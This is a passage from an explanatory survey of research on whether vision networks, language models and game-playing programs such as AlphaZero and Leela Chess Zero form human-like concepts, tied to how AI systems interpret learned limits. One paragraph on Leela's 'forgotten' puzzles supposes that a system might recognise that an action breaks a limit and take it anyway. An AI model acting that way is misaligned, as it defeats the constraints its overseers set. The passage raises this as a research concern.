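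Raugel and colleagues also trained three otherwise identical models, each on 10 million images of a different kind (everyday photographs, satellite pictures or microscope images of cells). All three became more brain-like with training, but the one trained on everyday photographs ended up closest to the human brain. Models came to match early visual areas quickly but needed far more training to match the prefrontal cortex, where larger models had their clearest advantage.

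*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) also reports that better-performing vision models tend to be more similar to one another and to human visual cortex.

These findings do not directly contradict the decline in IT fit. Raugel and colleagues followed one family of models that learned without labels, while Linsley and colleagues ranked many families by how well they reproduced ImageNet's labels. Human brain scans also pool the activity of many neurons, so they can miss differences that electrodes in a monkey's cortex would detect.

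The scores may also be close to their ceiling. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that very different vision models fit human visual cortex about equally well. With the linear-map method, the best of them predicted a person's brain activity as well as or better than another person's brain activity did. These networks are unlikely to be more like a human brain than another human brain is, so the method probably can no longer distinguish a close likeness from a superficial one.

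### Behaviour keeps improving where brain fit levels off

Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 image networks under controlled conditions and fitted a curve to each kind of likeness. Behavioural likeness was the degree to which a network confused the same objects as primates did on 240 images. With C as the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations, the curves were

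behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06) and brain fit = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16).

On these curves, behaviour approaches a perfect score of 1, while brain fit levels off at 0.48. Each halving of behaviour's remaining gap takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much computation, compared with about 76 times as much for brain fit. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

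They found that brain fit levelled off, whereas Linsley and colleagues found that it fell, but both studies show that brain fit can change separately from behaviour. Linsley and colleagues also cite several studies in which more accurate networks agree more with people about what an image shows, and even make mistakes more like theirs. A network can therefore get better at imitating human answers while its internal activity stops becoming more brain-like. The two skull networks are an extreme example, since they drew the same picture with different internals.

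Training data did more than network size to make networks resemble people and brains. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that most extra computation is best used for training on more images. A network trained only on handwritten digits gained almost nothing. *Human alignment of neural network representations* reports that enlarging networks trained on ImageNet made them more accurate but did not consistently bring their odd-one-out choices closer to people's. Networks trained on images with text, or on larger and more varied collections, did substantially better.

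People and networks both make few mistakes on clear images, so their agreement there can be uninformative. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the errors people and networks make on distorted photographs. The same setting can be mild for one distortion and severe for another, so they sorted 65 distortion conditions by how much each reduced human accuracy. At the most extreme level, people were guessing and no longer made the same mistakes as one another, so there was no shared human pattern for a network to match.

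The most human-like network design depended on how distorted the images were. Two common designs swapped rank between moderate and severe distortion, while models trained on both images and text were the most consistent. On moderately distorted images, several models came close to people in their choice of wrong labels. But people still matched each other more closely than they matched any model in which images they got wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that people share visual features that the models use less.

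### Language: gains that depend on the kind of meaning

An average score can also hide differences between concepts. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) examined ten dimensions of meaning separately, including space, time, emotion, causality and animacy (how far a word relates to living things). Twenty people and five language models rated 766 nouns and verbs from eight stories told in Mandarin on each dimension.

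The researchers ranked the models in the order GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-v3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Models later in this order gave ratings closer to people's on eight of the ten dimensions. Emotion and animacy showed no significant trend.

The study then tested whether the ratings captured meanings that a speaker and a listener share. One speaker told the stories while a scanner recorded the magnetic fields of the speaker's brain, and 22 listeners later heard the recording in the same scanner. For each dimension, the analysis had three steps:

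1. Estimate the part of the speaker's brain activity that follows the words' ratings.
2. Use that part to predict the listeners' brain activity, beyond what the sounds of speech already predict.
3. Check how much a language model's ratings add to a prediction that already uses all ten human ratings.

The score for the third step is

overlap = R²(human ratings) / R²(human and model ratings),

where R² is the share of variation explained. If human ratings explain 4% of the variation and adding a model's emotion ratings raises this to 5%, the overlap is 4 / 5 = 0.8. A score of 1 means that the model's ratings add nothing to the human ones.

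| Dimension | Ratings: closer to people in higher-ranked models? | Brain patterns: more overlap in higher-ranked models? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | No clear trend | No clear trend |
| Animacy | No clear trend | Yes |
| Causality | Yes | No clear trend |
| Perception, movement, space, time, socialness, attention, drive | Yes | Yes |

With all ten dimensions combined, the models' ratings predicted the listeners' brain activity about as well as the human ratings did. However, a classifier that used both the location and the timing of the predicted activity could distinguish the human-based patterns from those of every model.

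A model may have a concept even if the trend for that concept is flat. Every model's ratings of emotion and animacy, including GPT-3.5's, correlated significantly with people's. In the brain patterns, however, emotion had the lowest overlap of the ten dimensions, and that overlap did not improve. Raters scored only emotion from negative to positive, so it may not be fully comparable with the other dimensions.

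The rise for animacy also needs careful interpretation, because uninformative ratings would add nothing to the human ones and so would score an overlap of 1. When Hong and colleagues instead compared how the brain patterns for the ten dimensions were arranged relative to one another, the models differed most from people on animacy.

The evidence about scale is weaker than it may look in the charts. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models, so the ranking relies on outside estimates, and Hong and colleagues treat it only as a rough order of capability. The study also used the models' answers to rating questions, not their internal representations, so it shows how models describe the meanings of single words, not which concepts they use when they act. Even so, a gap in emotion, animacy and causality is a concern, because a limit such as "do not cause distress to any person" depends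 on all three.

### Does the benefit of size come from longer vectors?

Other studies compare language models' internal representations with the brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-scan studies published from 2023 to 2025, most of which used the linear-map method. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better. Antonello and colleagues, for example, found that the fit improved with the logarithm of model size. Another reviewed study, by Hosseini and colleagues, found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, already fitted almost as well as models trained on billions.

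The review also describes the serious objection that width can inflate brain scores, as it does some similarity scores between networks. Larger models have longer vectors, which give the linear map more inputs.

Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*, tested the objection on three sets of reading times and two sets of brain scans. They first confirmed the usual finding that larger models predict human data better. Across 25 models from five families, this held significantly on three of the five sets. They then paired each of a series of Pythia models with an untrained model of the same design and vector length. Larger untrained models also predicted most of the data better than smaller ones.

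Subtracting the twin's score shows how much training contributed. Suppose a small model scores 0.10 and its twin 0.04, while a large model scores 0.13 and its twin 0.12. The large model scores higher, but training added 0.06 to the small model's score and only 0.01 to the large model's.

The real results followed this pattern. Lin and colleagues compared trained and untrained models at four depths on each of the five data sets. The contribution of training shrank significantly as models grew in 14 of the 20 comparisons, and it also tended to shrink in the other six, but not significantly. On three of the data sets, the contribution fell to zero at a few billion parameters.

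Lin and colleagues found that most scores on the two data sets they checked were well below the ceiling set by noise in the human data, which no model can predict, so large models generally still had room to improve. The reversal also held when they used a form of regression that guards against fitting noise. They also describe a study by AlKhamissi and colleagues that compared the same number of units from every model and found that fit neither rose nor fell with size.

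These results weaken the claim that larger language models represent language more as brains do, but they don't show that larger models have lost human concepts. Even an untrained network carries information about which words came before and where a sentence began, which a linear map can use to predict brain activity. If that information accounts for most of what the map can predict, learned concepts will barely affect the score, whether or not they are human. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the literature as a whole supports convergence, but accept that neither size nor skill at predicting text fully explains it.

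### Categories and their typical members

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether models group things as people do. It used classic psychology experiments from the 1970s, in which people judged how well each of 1,049 items fitted one of 34 categories. They judged a robin to be a typical bird, for instance, and a dress to be more typical clothing than a sticking plaster.

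The researchers took the representations of these words from more than 40 language models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, and used an algorithm to sort them into clusters. They scored how well the clusters matched human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. Model size did not predict scores well. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models 100 times larger.

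Models matched people much less closely on which members of a category were typical. The researchers measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2, although BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated the categories best were worse at ordering the items within them.

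Shani and colleagues argue that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. Their evidence is a score that penalises both the number of distinctions in a set of clusters and the spread within each cluster. The models' clusters scored better than the human categories. But the clustering algorithm works by minimising that same spread, so the models' clusters had a built-in advantage over categories that people formed for other purposes.

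The typicality result is more relevant to goal limits, which are most open to dispute in borderline cases, such as the well water. A model that sorts most items correctly but ranks their typicality differently from people may also draw the category's boundary in a different place. But the distance between two word representations is only one measure of typicality, and a model might still judge a borderline case as people do when given a full description.

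### Having a concept and representing it as a brain does

A network's ability to predict brain activity is a poor test of whether it has a concept, because a network can have either without the other. Gokce and Schrimpf found that convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, predicted brain activity fairly well even with random connection strengths, before they had learned a concept such as "cow".

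A network can also make the same distinctions as people but organise them differently. *Human alignment of neural network representations* reports that a linear transformation, fitted to some of people's odd-one-out choices, brought networks much closer to people on images left out of the fitting and on two other sets of similarity judgements. A linear transformation can only reweight and recombine what a representation already contains, so the networks already had much of the information behind people's choices but weighted it differently.

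A learned limit depends on which cases the system applies a concept to and whether it acts on the concept, not on its resemblance to a brain. Importance maps and patterns of error come closer to testing this than brain recordings do, and the results are mixed. Networks' errors have become more like people's, but the most accurate image networks rely on features that people consider irrelevant.

No single curve fits all of these results. The clearest decline, in how closely networks' importance maps match people's, has the shape that Olah's curve predicts for networks that pass human ability. But training networks towards human maps removes the decline without reducing accuracy, so networks do not seem to need alien strategies to perform at this level. Much of the remaining variation depends on what a network learned from and which concept researchers tested.

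The image networks are also superhuman only in a weak sense. People chose ImageNet's labels, so a network beats the human score by matching those labels more often than five human volunteers did. The test doesn't measure whether a network draws useful distinctions that people have never drawn, and a network can raise its score by learning the habits of the photographers and labellers.

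## Looking for human concepts in self-taught chess and Go programs

Image networks and language models may copy human concepts from their training labels and text. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), is a better test because it learned only by playing against itself. It started with random connection strengths and went on to beat top human players and the previous generation of chess programs.

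### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and a number between −1 and 1 for the expected result. The search runs simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows promising moves to a new position, which the network evaluates, and the search uses these evaluations to revise its choice of move. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move.

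The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, so the network can improve by learning from it. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's move probabilities and the result of the game. The improved network then makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from. McGrath and colleagues ran this process for a million training steps of 4,096 positions each.

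The study examined AlphaZero's network without the search. AlphaZero's superhuman results come from the network and the search together, so the concepts it found are in a component that plays less well on its own.

### What the probes found

The researchers took positions from 100,000 human games and labelled them with two sets of concepts. One set came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program with a hand-written evaluation formula. The formula includes terms for material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and space. The other set was 116 concepts that the researchers programmed themselves, such as pins and forks. They fitted a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers and at many stages of training.

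Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, and the probes were sparse: a penalty pushed most of their weights to zero. Sparsity makes it harder for a probe to construct a concept that the network lacks, but it can also make the probe miss concepts that the network spreads over many units. For example, the network might use a different unit for each square to represent that a queen there can be captured. A sparse probe might use only the units for the squares where queens are captured most often.

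For concepts with a numerical value, the score was

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c is the concept's value in a position, ĉ is the probe's estimate and c̄ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0. An accuracy of 90% becomes 0.8.

Many concepts were barely decodable until about 32,000 training steps, when their scores rose sharply. In the trained network, scores typically climbed over the first ten layers and then levelled off. Even Stockfish's total evaluation of a position reached an r² above 0.75. McGrath and colleagues repeated the analysis on a second training run, and the concepts developed in much the same way. Scores for a few concepts stayed close to zero throughout. Many of the poorly decoded concepts involved pawns, possibly because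 the probes were sparse and there are more pawns on the board than other pieces.

To relate the concepts to AlphaZero's own judgement, the researchers predicted the network's evaluation v from them:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b).

The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and the weights w indicate how strongly the evaluation varies with each concept. When the concepts were the differences in the number of each kind of piece, the weights settled after 128,000 steps near the values chess books usually give, which are three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. Among Stockfish's broader terms, material and space had some weight by 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000.

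Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, described a similar order after reviewing games between successive versions, which he did before seeing the other results. The version at 32,000 steps had won all 100 games against the one at 16,000, which he put down to a better grasp of material. He thought the main advance by 64,000 steps was in king safety.

### Lost, refined or moved?

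Some of Stockfish's evaluation terms became harder to decode from AlphaZero's network as it improved. Its "threats" term became easier to decode at first, then harder. After about 100,000 training steps, its material score also became harder to decode from the late layers. In well-trained networks, threats, material and a related term called imbalance were easiest to decode from an early layer and much harder to decode from later ones.

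A probe's score for a concept may fall because the network has lost the concept, replaced it with a better one, or begun to store it in a form that the probe can't read. A change in the direction that represents the concept is not enough to explain the fall, because the researchers fitted new probes at every stage and layer. They suggest that later layers may use the information and then discard it, or encode it in a more complex, nonlinear way.

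Measuring against Stockfish 8 is also a problem, because it is weaker than AlphaZero. Suppose Stockfish's formula counts every threat, and the early network does the same. If the later network ignores threats that can't be carried out, such as those by a pinned piece, its concept of threats is better but its score could fall.

| Position | Stockfish's count | Early network | Later network |
|---|---|---|---|
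| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D, with two empty threats | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A probe that predicts Stockfish's count from the network's count scores 1 on the early network but at most 0.40 on the later one, even though the later network has the better concept. The score would stay high only if the later network also kept the old count.

Three of the study's findings support refinement. Narrower threat concepts, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, remained highly decodable. The probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate became more accurate all the way through the network. The simple difference in piece counts became more decodable in later layers, while Stockfish's material score, which adjusts for features of the position, became less decodable.

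Third, in 12 of the positions where the probe was furthest off, it rated White's chances higher than Stockfish's formula did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for this because another part of the program plays out exchanges before applying it. AlphaZero's network has to anticipate more of the exchange itself, so these "errors" reflect a sensible difference between the programs.

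This evidence makes complete loss unlikely, but doesn't establish that refinement caused the fall in the threats score. Researchers could test this by comparing the network with a stronger program's assessment of threats, or by using more flexible probes. Changing the concept directly is harder because chess concepts are entangled. For instance, if a queen shields its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check.

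Refining a concept could also change what a limit based on it allows. Suppose a program had learned never to allow more than three threats. In the invented example, position D breaks that rule under the old count but satisfies it under the new one. As with the water cap, whether this change is good depends on the rule's purpose.

### What the human concepts leave out

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think to test, so McGrath and colleagues also split each layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns without using labels, for 720 in all. Some were easy to recognise. For example, one in the third layer appeared to represent how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. However, most patterns in later layers remained unexplained.

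The gap matters because these late layers are closest to the choice of move. Some of the patterns may be human concepts in an unfamiliar form, and others may be unknown to people. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports AlphaZero concepts that were new even to grandmasters.

Separate training runs also came to prefer different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, White's third move attacks a black knight with a bishop. Four versions of AlphaZero, trained from different random starting points, gave these probabilities to Black's two main replies:

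| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring out the other knight (the Berlin defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Push a pawn to attack the bishop | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Many experts consider the two replies equally good, so neither preference is a mistake. But when several options score about equally in training, having similar concepts evidently does not determine which one a system will choose. In the lake example, the two readings of the cap scored exactly equally, so different training runs could settle on different readings just as arbitrarily.

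AlphaZero's first moves also became less varied during training, whereas those of human players became more varied over the centuries. At the start of training, the network gave all 20 possible first moves almost the same probability, an uncertainty of 4.32 bits. After a million steps, the uncertainty had fallen to 2.86 bits on average. In recorded human games, it rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century.

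### The vocabulary of Go players

Human chess concepts are easy to test because programmers have already turned many of them into formulas. Go players use terms, such as "good shape", that are hard to define by rule. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, therefore used written comments instead of formulas. Their main data were 458,182 comments from 9,524 games that volunteers had reviewed for other players. They trained a probe to predict, from a network's representation of a position, whether the comment on that position contained a particular Go term.

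They compared a network that had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games with ELF OpenGo, which had learned through reinforcement learning, much like AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero. The scores below use the same ranking scale as the truthfulness probes described earlier, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Word | Rough meaning | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
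| Ko | Repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Empty space surrounded by one colour | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Force | Require an immediate answer | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The word probes test whether a network's representation predicts what a person will find worth mentioning, and reviewers often leave obvious things unmentioned. A network can therefore represent eyes well and still score low for "eye". When Tomlin and colleagues instead used simple rules to detect eyes, walls, cuts and ladders on the board, the average scores were 0.96 and 0.98.

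The two networks' scores correlated at 0.97 across the words. Nearly the same words were easy to predict from a program that learned largely without human examples as from one that imitated players. Some of this agreement probably comes from the words themselves, since a term with several meanings will be hard to predict from any network. Ordinary words can also track the state of the game. "Opponents", for example, scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than "atari". But as a group, Go terms were significantly more predictable than ordinary words.

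Patterns that a simple rule can detect were easiest to decode from the early layers of both networks, while players' vocabulary was easiest to decode from the late ones. In chess, by contrast, several of Stockfish's terms became harder to decode in AlphaZero's late layers, and *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) also reports that human concepts fade with depth. Whether human concepts fade towards the output therefore depends on which concepts researchers test and how they label them.

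### Using a concept to win

None of these probes shows that a program uses the concepts it represents. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested both representation and use in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. One of its basic concepts is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two possible links between them. If the opponent blocks one link, the player can complete the other.

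For each of nine concepts, the researchers trained probes and built 100 test boards. On a board that tests the bridge concept, for example, the program wins if it answers the block correctly and loses if it doesn't. By the end of training, an AlphaZero-style program could use all the constructive concepts to win. The full program with search passed the tests earlier in training than the network alone. This suggests the search found the concepts first and the network then learned them from the search's choices.

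Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that a program could pass these tests by learning only to interrupt winning chains, because the opponent was about to complete one on every test board. The study also did not check whether the network misplayed the boards on which it failed to recognise the concept.

### Future moves inside Leela Chess Zero

Studies of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero and one of the strongest chess programs, come closer to testing what drives a move. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report that a new network design added more than 100 points to Leela's Elo rating, enough to raise its expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to about 64%. Leela then beat Stockfish in several tournaments. They also found features for forks and pins, but in a sister model that predicts human moves, so those concepts could have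 been copied from human play.

Leela's recent networks keep a separate representation for each of the 64 squares, which makes information easier to locate. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined one such network without its search. The network alone is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. They asked whether it represents future moves as well as the current position.

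Their main method, *activation patching*, works as follows:

1. Take a puzzle that the network solves, and make a small change to the board that alters the network's preferred move.
2. Run the network on both boards.
3. Run it on the original board again, but replace the representation of one square at one layer with the one from the altered board.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct move falls.

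A large fall means that the network depended on the information stored on that square. Apart from the altered square and the square of the immediate move, the square that had the largest effect was the one the player would move to after the opponent's reply. Patching it in a middle layer would typically cut a 50% probability to 13%. Patching the most influential of the remaining squares would on average cut the same 50% to about 37%.

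A probe could also identify that later move with 92% accuracy. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the finding to positions up to seven moves ahead and reports that the network considers several lines of play.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Their results therefore show that look-ahead exists, but not that Leela generally relies on it. The selection also excluded puzzles where the network might have found the right move but not played it.

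### Solutions that the network finds but does not play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for those cases. They applied the network's move-choosing stage to its intermediate layers to see which move it would have played if the computation had stopped there. They collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output favoured another. In nearly half of them, the winning line ended in checkmate.

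The network's look-ahead still worked in these puzzles. Probes identified the player's next move after the opponent's reply with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Patching the square for that move also had an unusually large effect, as it had in Jenner's study. In 97% of cases, the network rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose.

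The forgotten solutions were mostly sacrifices, and the moves that replaced them were mostly quiet. To see whether a preference for safety was responsible, the researchers calculated how much each layer's choices would change a Stockfish concept on average:

average change = Σ (probability of a move) × (change in the concept after that move).

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the king-safety score by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 20. If a layer gives the sacrifice a probability of 70% and the quiet move 30%, the average change in the score is 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × 20 = −22. If a later layer gives the sacrifice only 20%, the average becomes +8. In the real network, the late layers shifted towards protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

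The researchers then steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 it had solved before. This is good evidence that a learned preference for safety contributes to the failures, though that preference probably isn't the whole explanation. The steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering did more than recover solutions the network already had. Puzzles also reward aggression more often than ordinary games do.

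When Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles with the search used in training, it gave the correct move 93.1% of the weight on average. This suggests the training objective was not at fault, because the network would have learned to play the winning move if such positions had come up in training. They were probably too rare, so a habit that works in ordinary games carried over to them. A system with a learned limit might likewise work out that an action breaks the limit but take the action anyway, because a habit from more common situations outweighs the limit.

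In actual games, Leela's search can correct the network. Given enough time, the full program found the forgotten solutions, though the network's final layer slowed it down.

### Tracing a single decision

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (April 2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues followed the computation through the whole of another Leela network, BT4. They broke its processing into thousands of features, using learned dictionaries like those described earlier for language models, and then wrote chess rules to check what a selection of the features responded to.

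Two numbers measure how well a feature matches a rule. *Precision* is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule, and *recall* is the share of cases fitting the rule that activate the feature.

| Feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Squares the player's own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| Squares an opposing rook defends along its row | 99.3% | 23.8% |
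| Exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Checkmate threat by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

Features for pieces matched human concepts exactly. The rook feature was almost always right when active, but it was active in less than a quarter of the cases a player would include. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network divides some concepts more finely than their rules do. Each feature would then cover fewer cases than the human concept, and someone monitoring only one feature would miss most cases. Other features remained hard to interpret.

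In the main case study, White can checkmate at once by capturing a pawn with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. To test whether the rook feature mattered, the researchers activated it on the target square, as if a black rook defended the pawn. The probability of the checkmating move fell to 9.3%. Capturing a defended pawn with the queen would be a mistake, so in this position the network used the concept much as a player would.

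The network gave the winning move too low a probability because of one of White's own pawns, which had no bearing on the checkmate. Switching off the feature that detected this pawn raised the move's probability to 90.6%, and removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues propose that the pawn made White's queen seem protected, so the network was less likely to move it. Their direct test supports only part of this explanation, because suppressing the queen-exchange feature that was supposed to carry the effect raised the probability by just 3.6 percentage points. The feature for White's own pawns had perfect precision and recall, so checking what it detects would not have revealed the fault, which was in how the network used it.

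## Extracting concepts that human experts did not have

Probes for named concepts can't find concepts that only the program has. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) instead started from AlphaZero's choices, extracted candidate concepts without human labels, and tested whether four of the world's best chess players could learn them.

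They write M for what a machine knows and H for what people know. M ∩ H is shared knowledge, such as the concept of check. H − M is knowledge that only people have, and M − H is knowledge that only the machine has. A famous candidate for M − H is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. David Silver of DeepMind recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that players learn to make this kind of move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth line and won the game.

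Schut and colleagues define machine-only knowledge to include both ideas that people lack and new ways of using ideas that people already have. They exclude moves that a program finds only because it calculates faster.

### From a preferred line of play to a vector

AlphaZero's search compares lines of play, which are sequences of moves and replies. Schut and colleagues assume that when the search rates one line clearly above another, some concept explains the difference. The better line may increase something, such as piece activity, or avoid something, such as losing a piece. They leave out pairs of lines that the search rates about equally, because the choice between those may be arbitrary.

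For each candidate concept, they take the preferred line and several inferior lines that branch off from it at different moves. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's representation of the position at step t of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the same for an inferior line. They then look for the vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it keeps the concept simple by making v sparse, like the chess probes described earlier. If the preferred line avoids something, the inequality is reversed.

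In an invented example with two-number representations:

| Step | Preferred line | Inferior line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |

A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so suppose the preferred line must score at least 1 higher. The solution is then v = (0.5, 0). The first number is higher in the preferred line at both steps. The second is higher at one step and lower at the other, so its weight in v is 0.

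The study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, checks the method on concepts that people already know. The researchers found vectors for the strategic themes in a collection of chess puzzles, then added each vector to AlphaZero's representations while it worked on puzzles with that theme. AlphaZero solved more of them, especially with vectors that had also separated unseen examples well. This suggests the method can find directions that affect the choice of move, but the test did not cover the new concepts.

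### Filtering for what is teachable and new

To decide where in the network to look, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. At each layer, they computed the *rank* of the representations, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe them all.

| Stage of the network | Rank, grandmasters' games | Rank, AlphaZero's games |
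|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 |
| Layer 19 | 7,857 | 8,269 |
| Layer 23, part of the move-choosing stage | 6,544 | 6,771 |

Representing AlphaZero's games in layer 19 took about 5% more directions than representing human games, although AlphaZero's positions were slightly less varied at the input. Schut and colleagues took this as a sign that these two layers might contain concepts absent from human games. They searched for such concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves.

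Many of the resulting vectors were likely to describe familiar ideas or to fit only one position. The first filter therefore tested whether another network could learn the concept from examples:

1. Collect positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line fits the vector.
2. Choose as the student the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that picks the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them.
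3. Train the student to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of these positions.
4. Test it on the rest.

Students trained on a concept's examples improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples could raise a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. Using this teaching test as a filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

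The second filter tested novelty. The researchers found the main directions in the representations of human games and, separately, in those of AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the same number of directions from each set:

novelty = error using human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions.

Suppose human games vary only in the first two of three numbers, while AlphaZero's games vary in all three. Rebuilding the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8) from the human directions leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64, and rebuilding it from AlphaZero's leaves none, so its novelty is the difference, 0.64. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error for every number of directions the researchers used. This requirement removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would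 pass both.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, and no two received the same set. They first solved about four puzzles per concept. Next, they saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, with no description of the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

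| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. The smallest standard error consistent with their totals is about 0.32. The gain could still be statistically significant, but it is less certain than they report. If teaching had no effect, and each of the ten concepts where performance changed was equally likely to improve or get worse, eight or more would improve about 5% of the time.

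Some wrong answers may have come from players who had partly learned the concept. After the teaching stage, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. The preprint describes one player who apparently failed to learn a concept that involved playing for space while a pawn behind. The player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching, but in a later puzzle considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it because the opponent could try to keep the extra material.

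### A detour with a bishop

In one puzzle, White has to decide where to put a bishop. The grandmaster moved it straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first moved it to a more advanced square, where Black could chase it away by pushing a pawn. The bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The resulting position was the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn had advanced one square.

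That pawn had helped shelter Black's king. In one possible continuation, White gives up the queen, worth nine pawns, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White gets no immediate attack in return and continues to bring out more pieces. White still has the better position because the pawn's move left Black's king exposed enough, and would be losing if the pawn had stayed where it was.

Human players know about provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, but Schut and colleagues consider it potentially new to provoke a weakness as part of a long-term plan to prepare for a queen sacrifice. Another puzzle for the same concept involves a pawn sacrifice that opens lines near White's own king. The researchers accept that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common for AlphaZero, and they warn that their descriptions may oversimplify the concepts.

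### Did the players learn concepts, and were they new?

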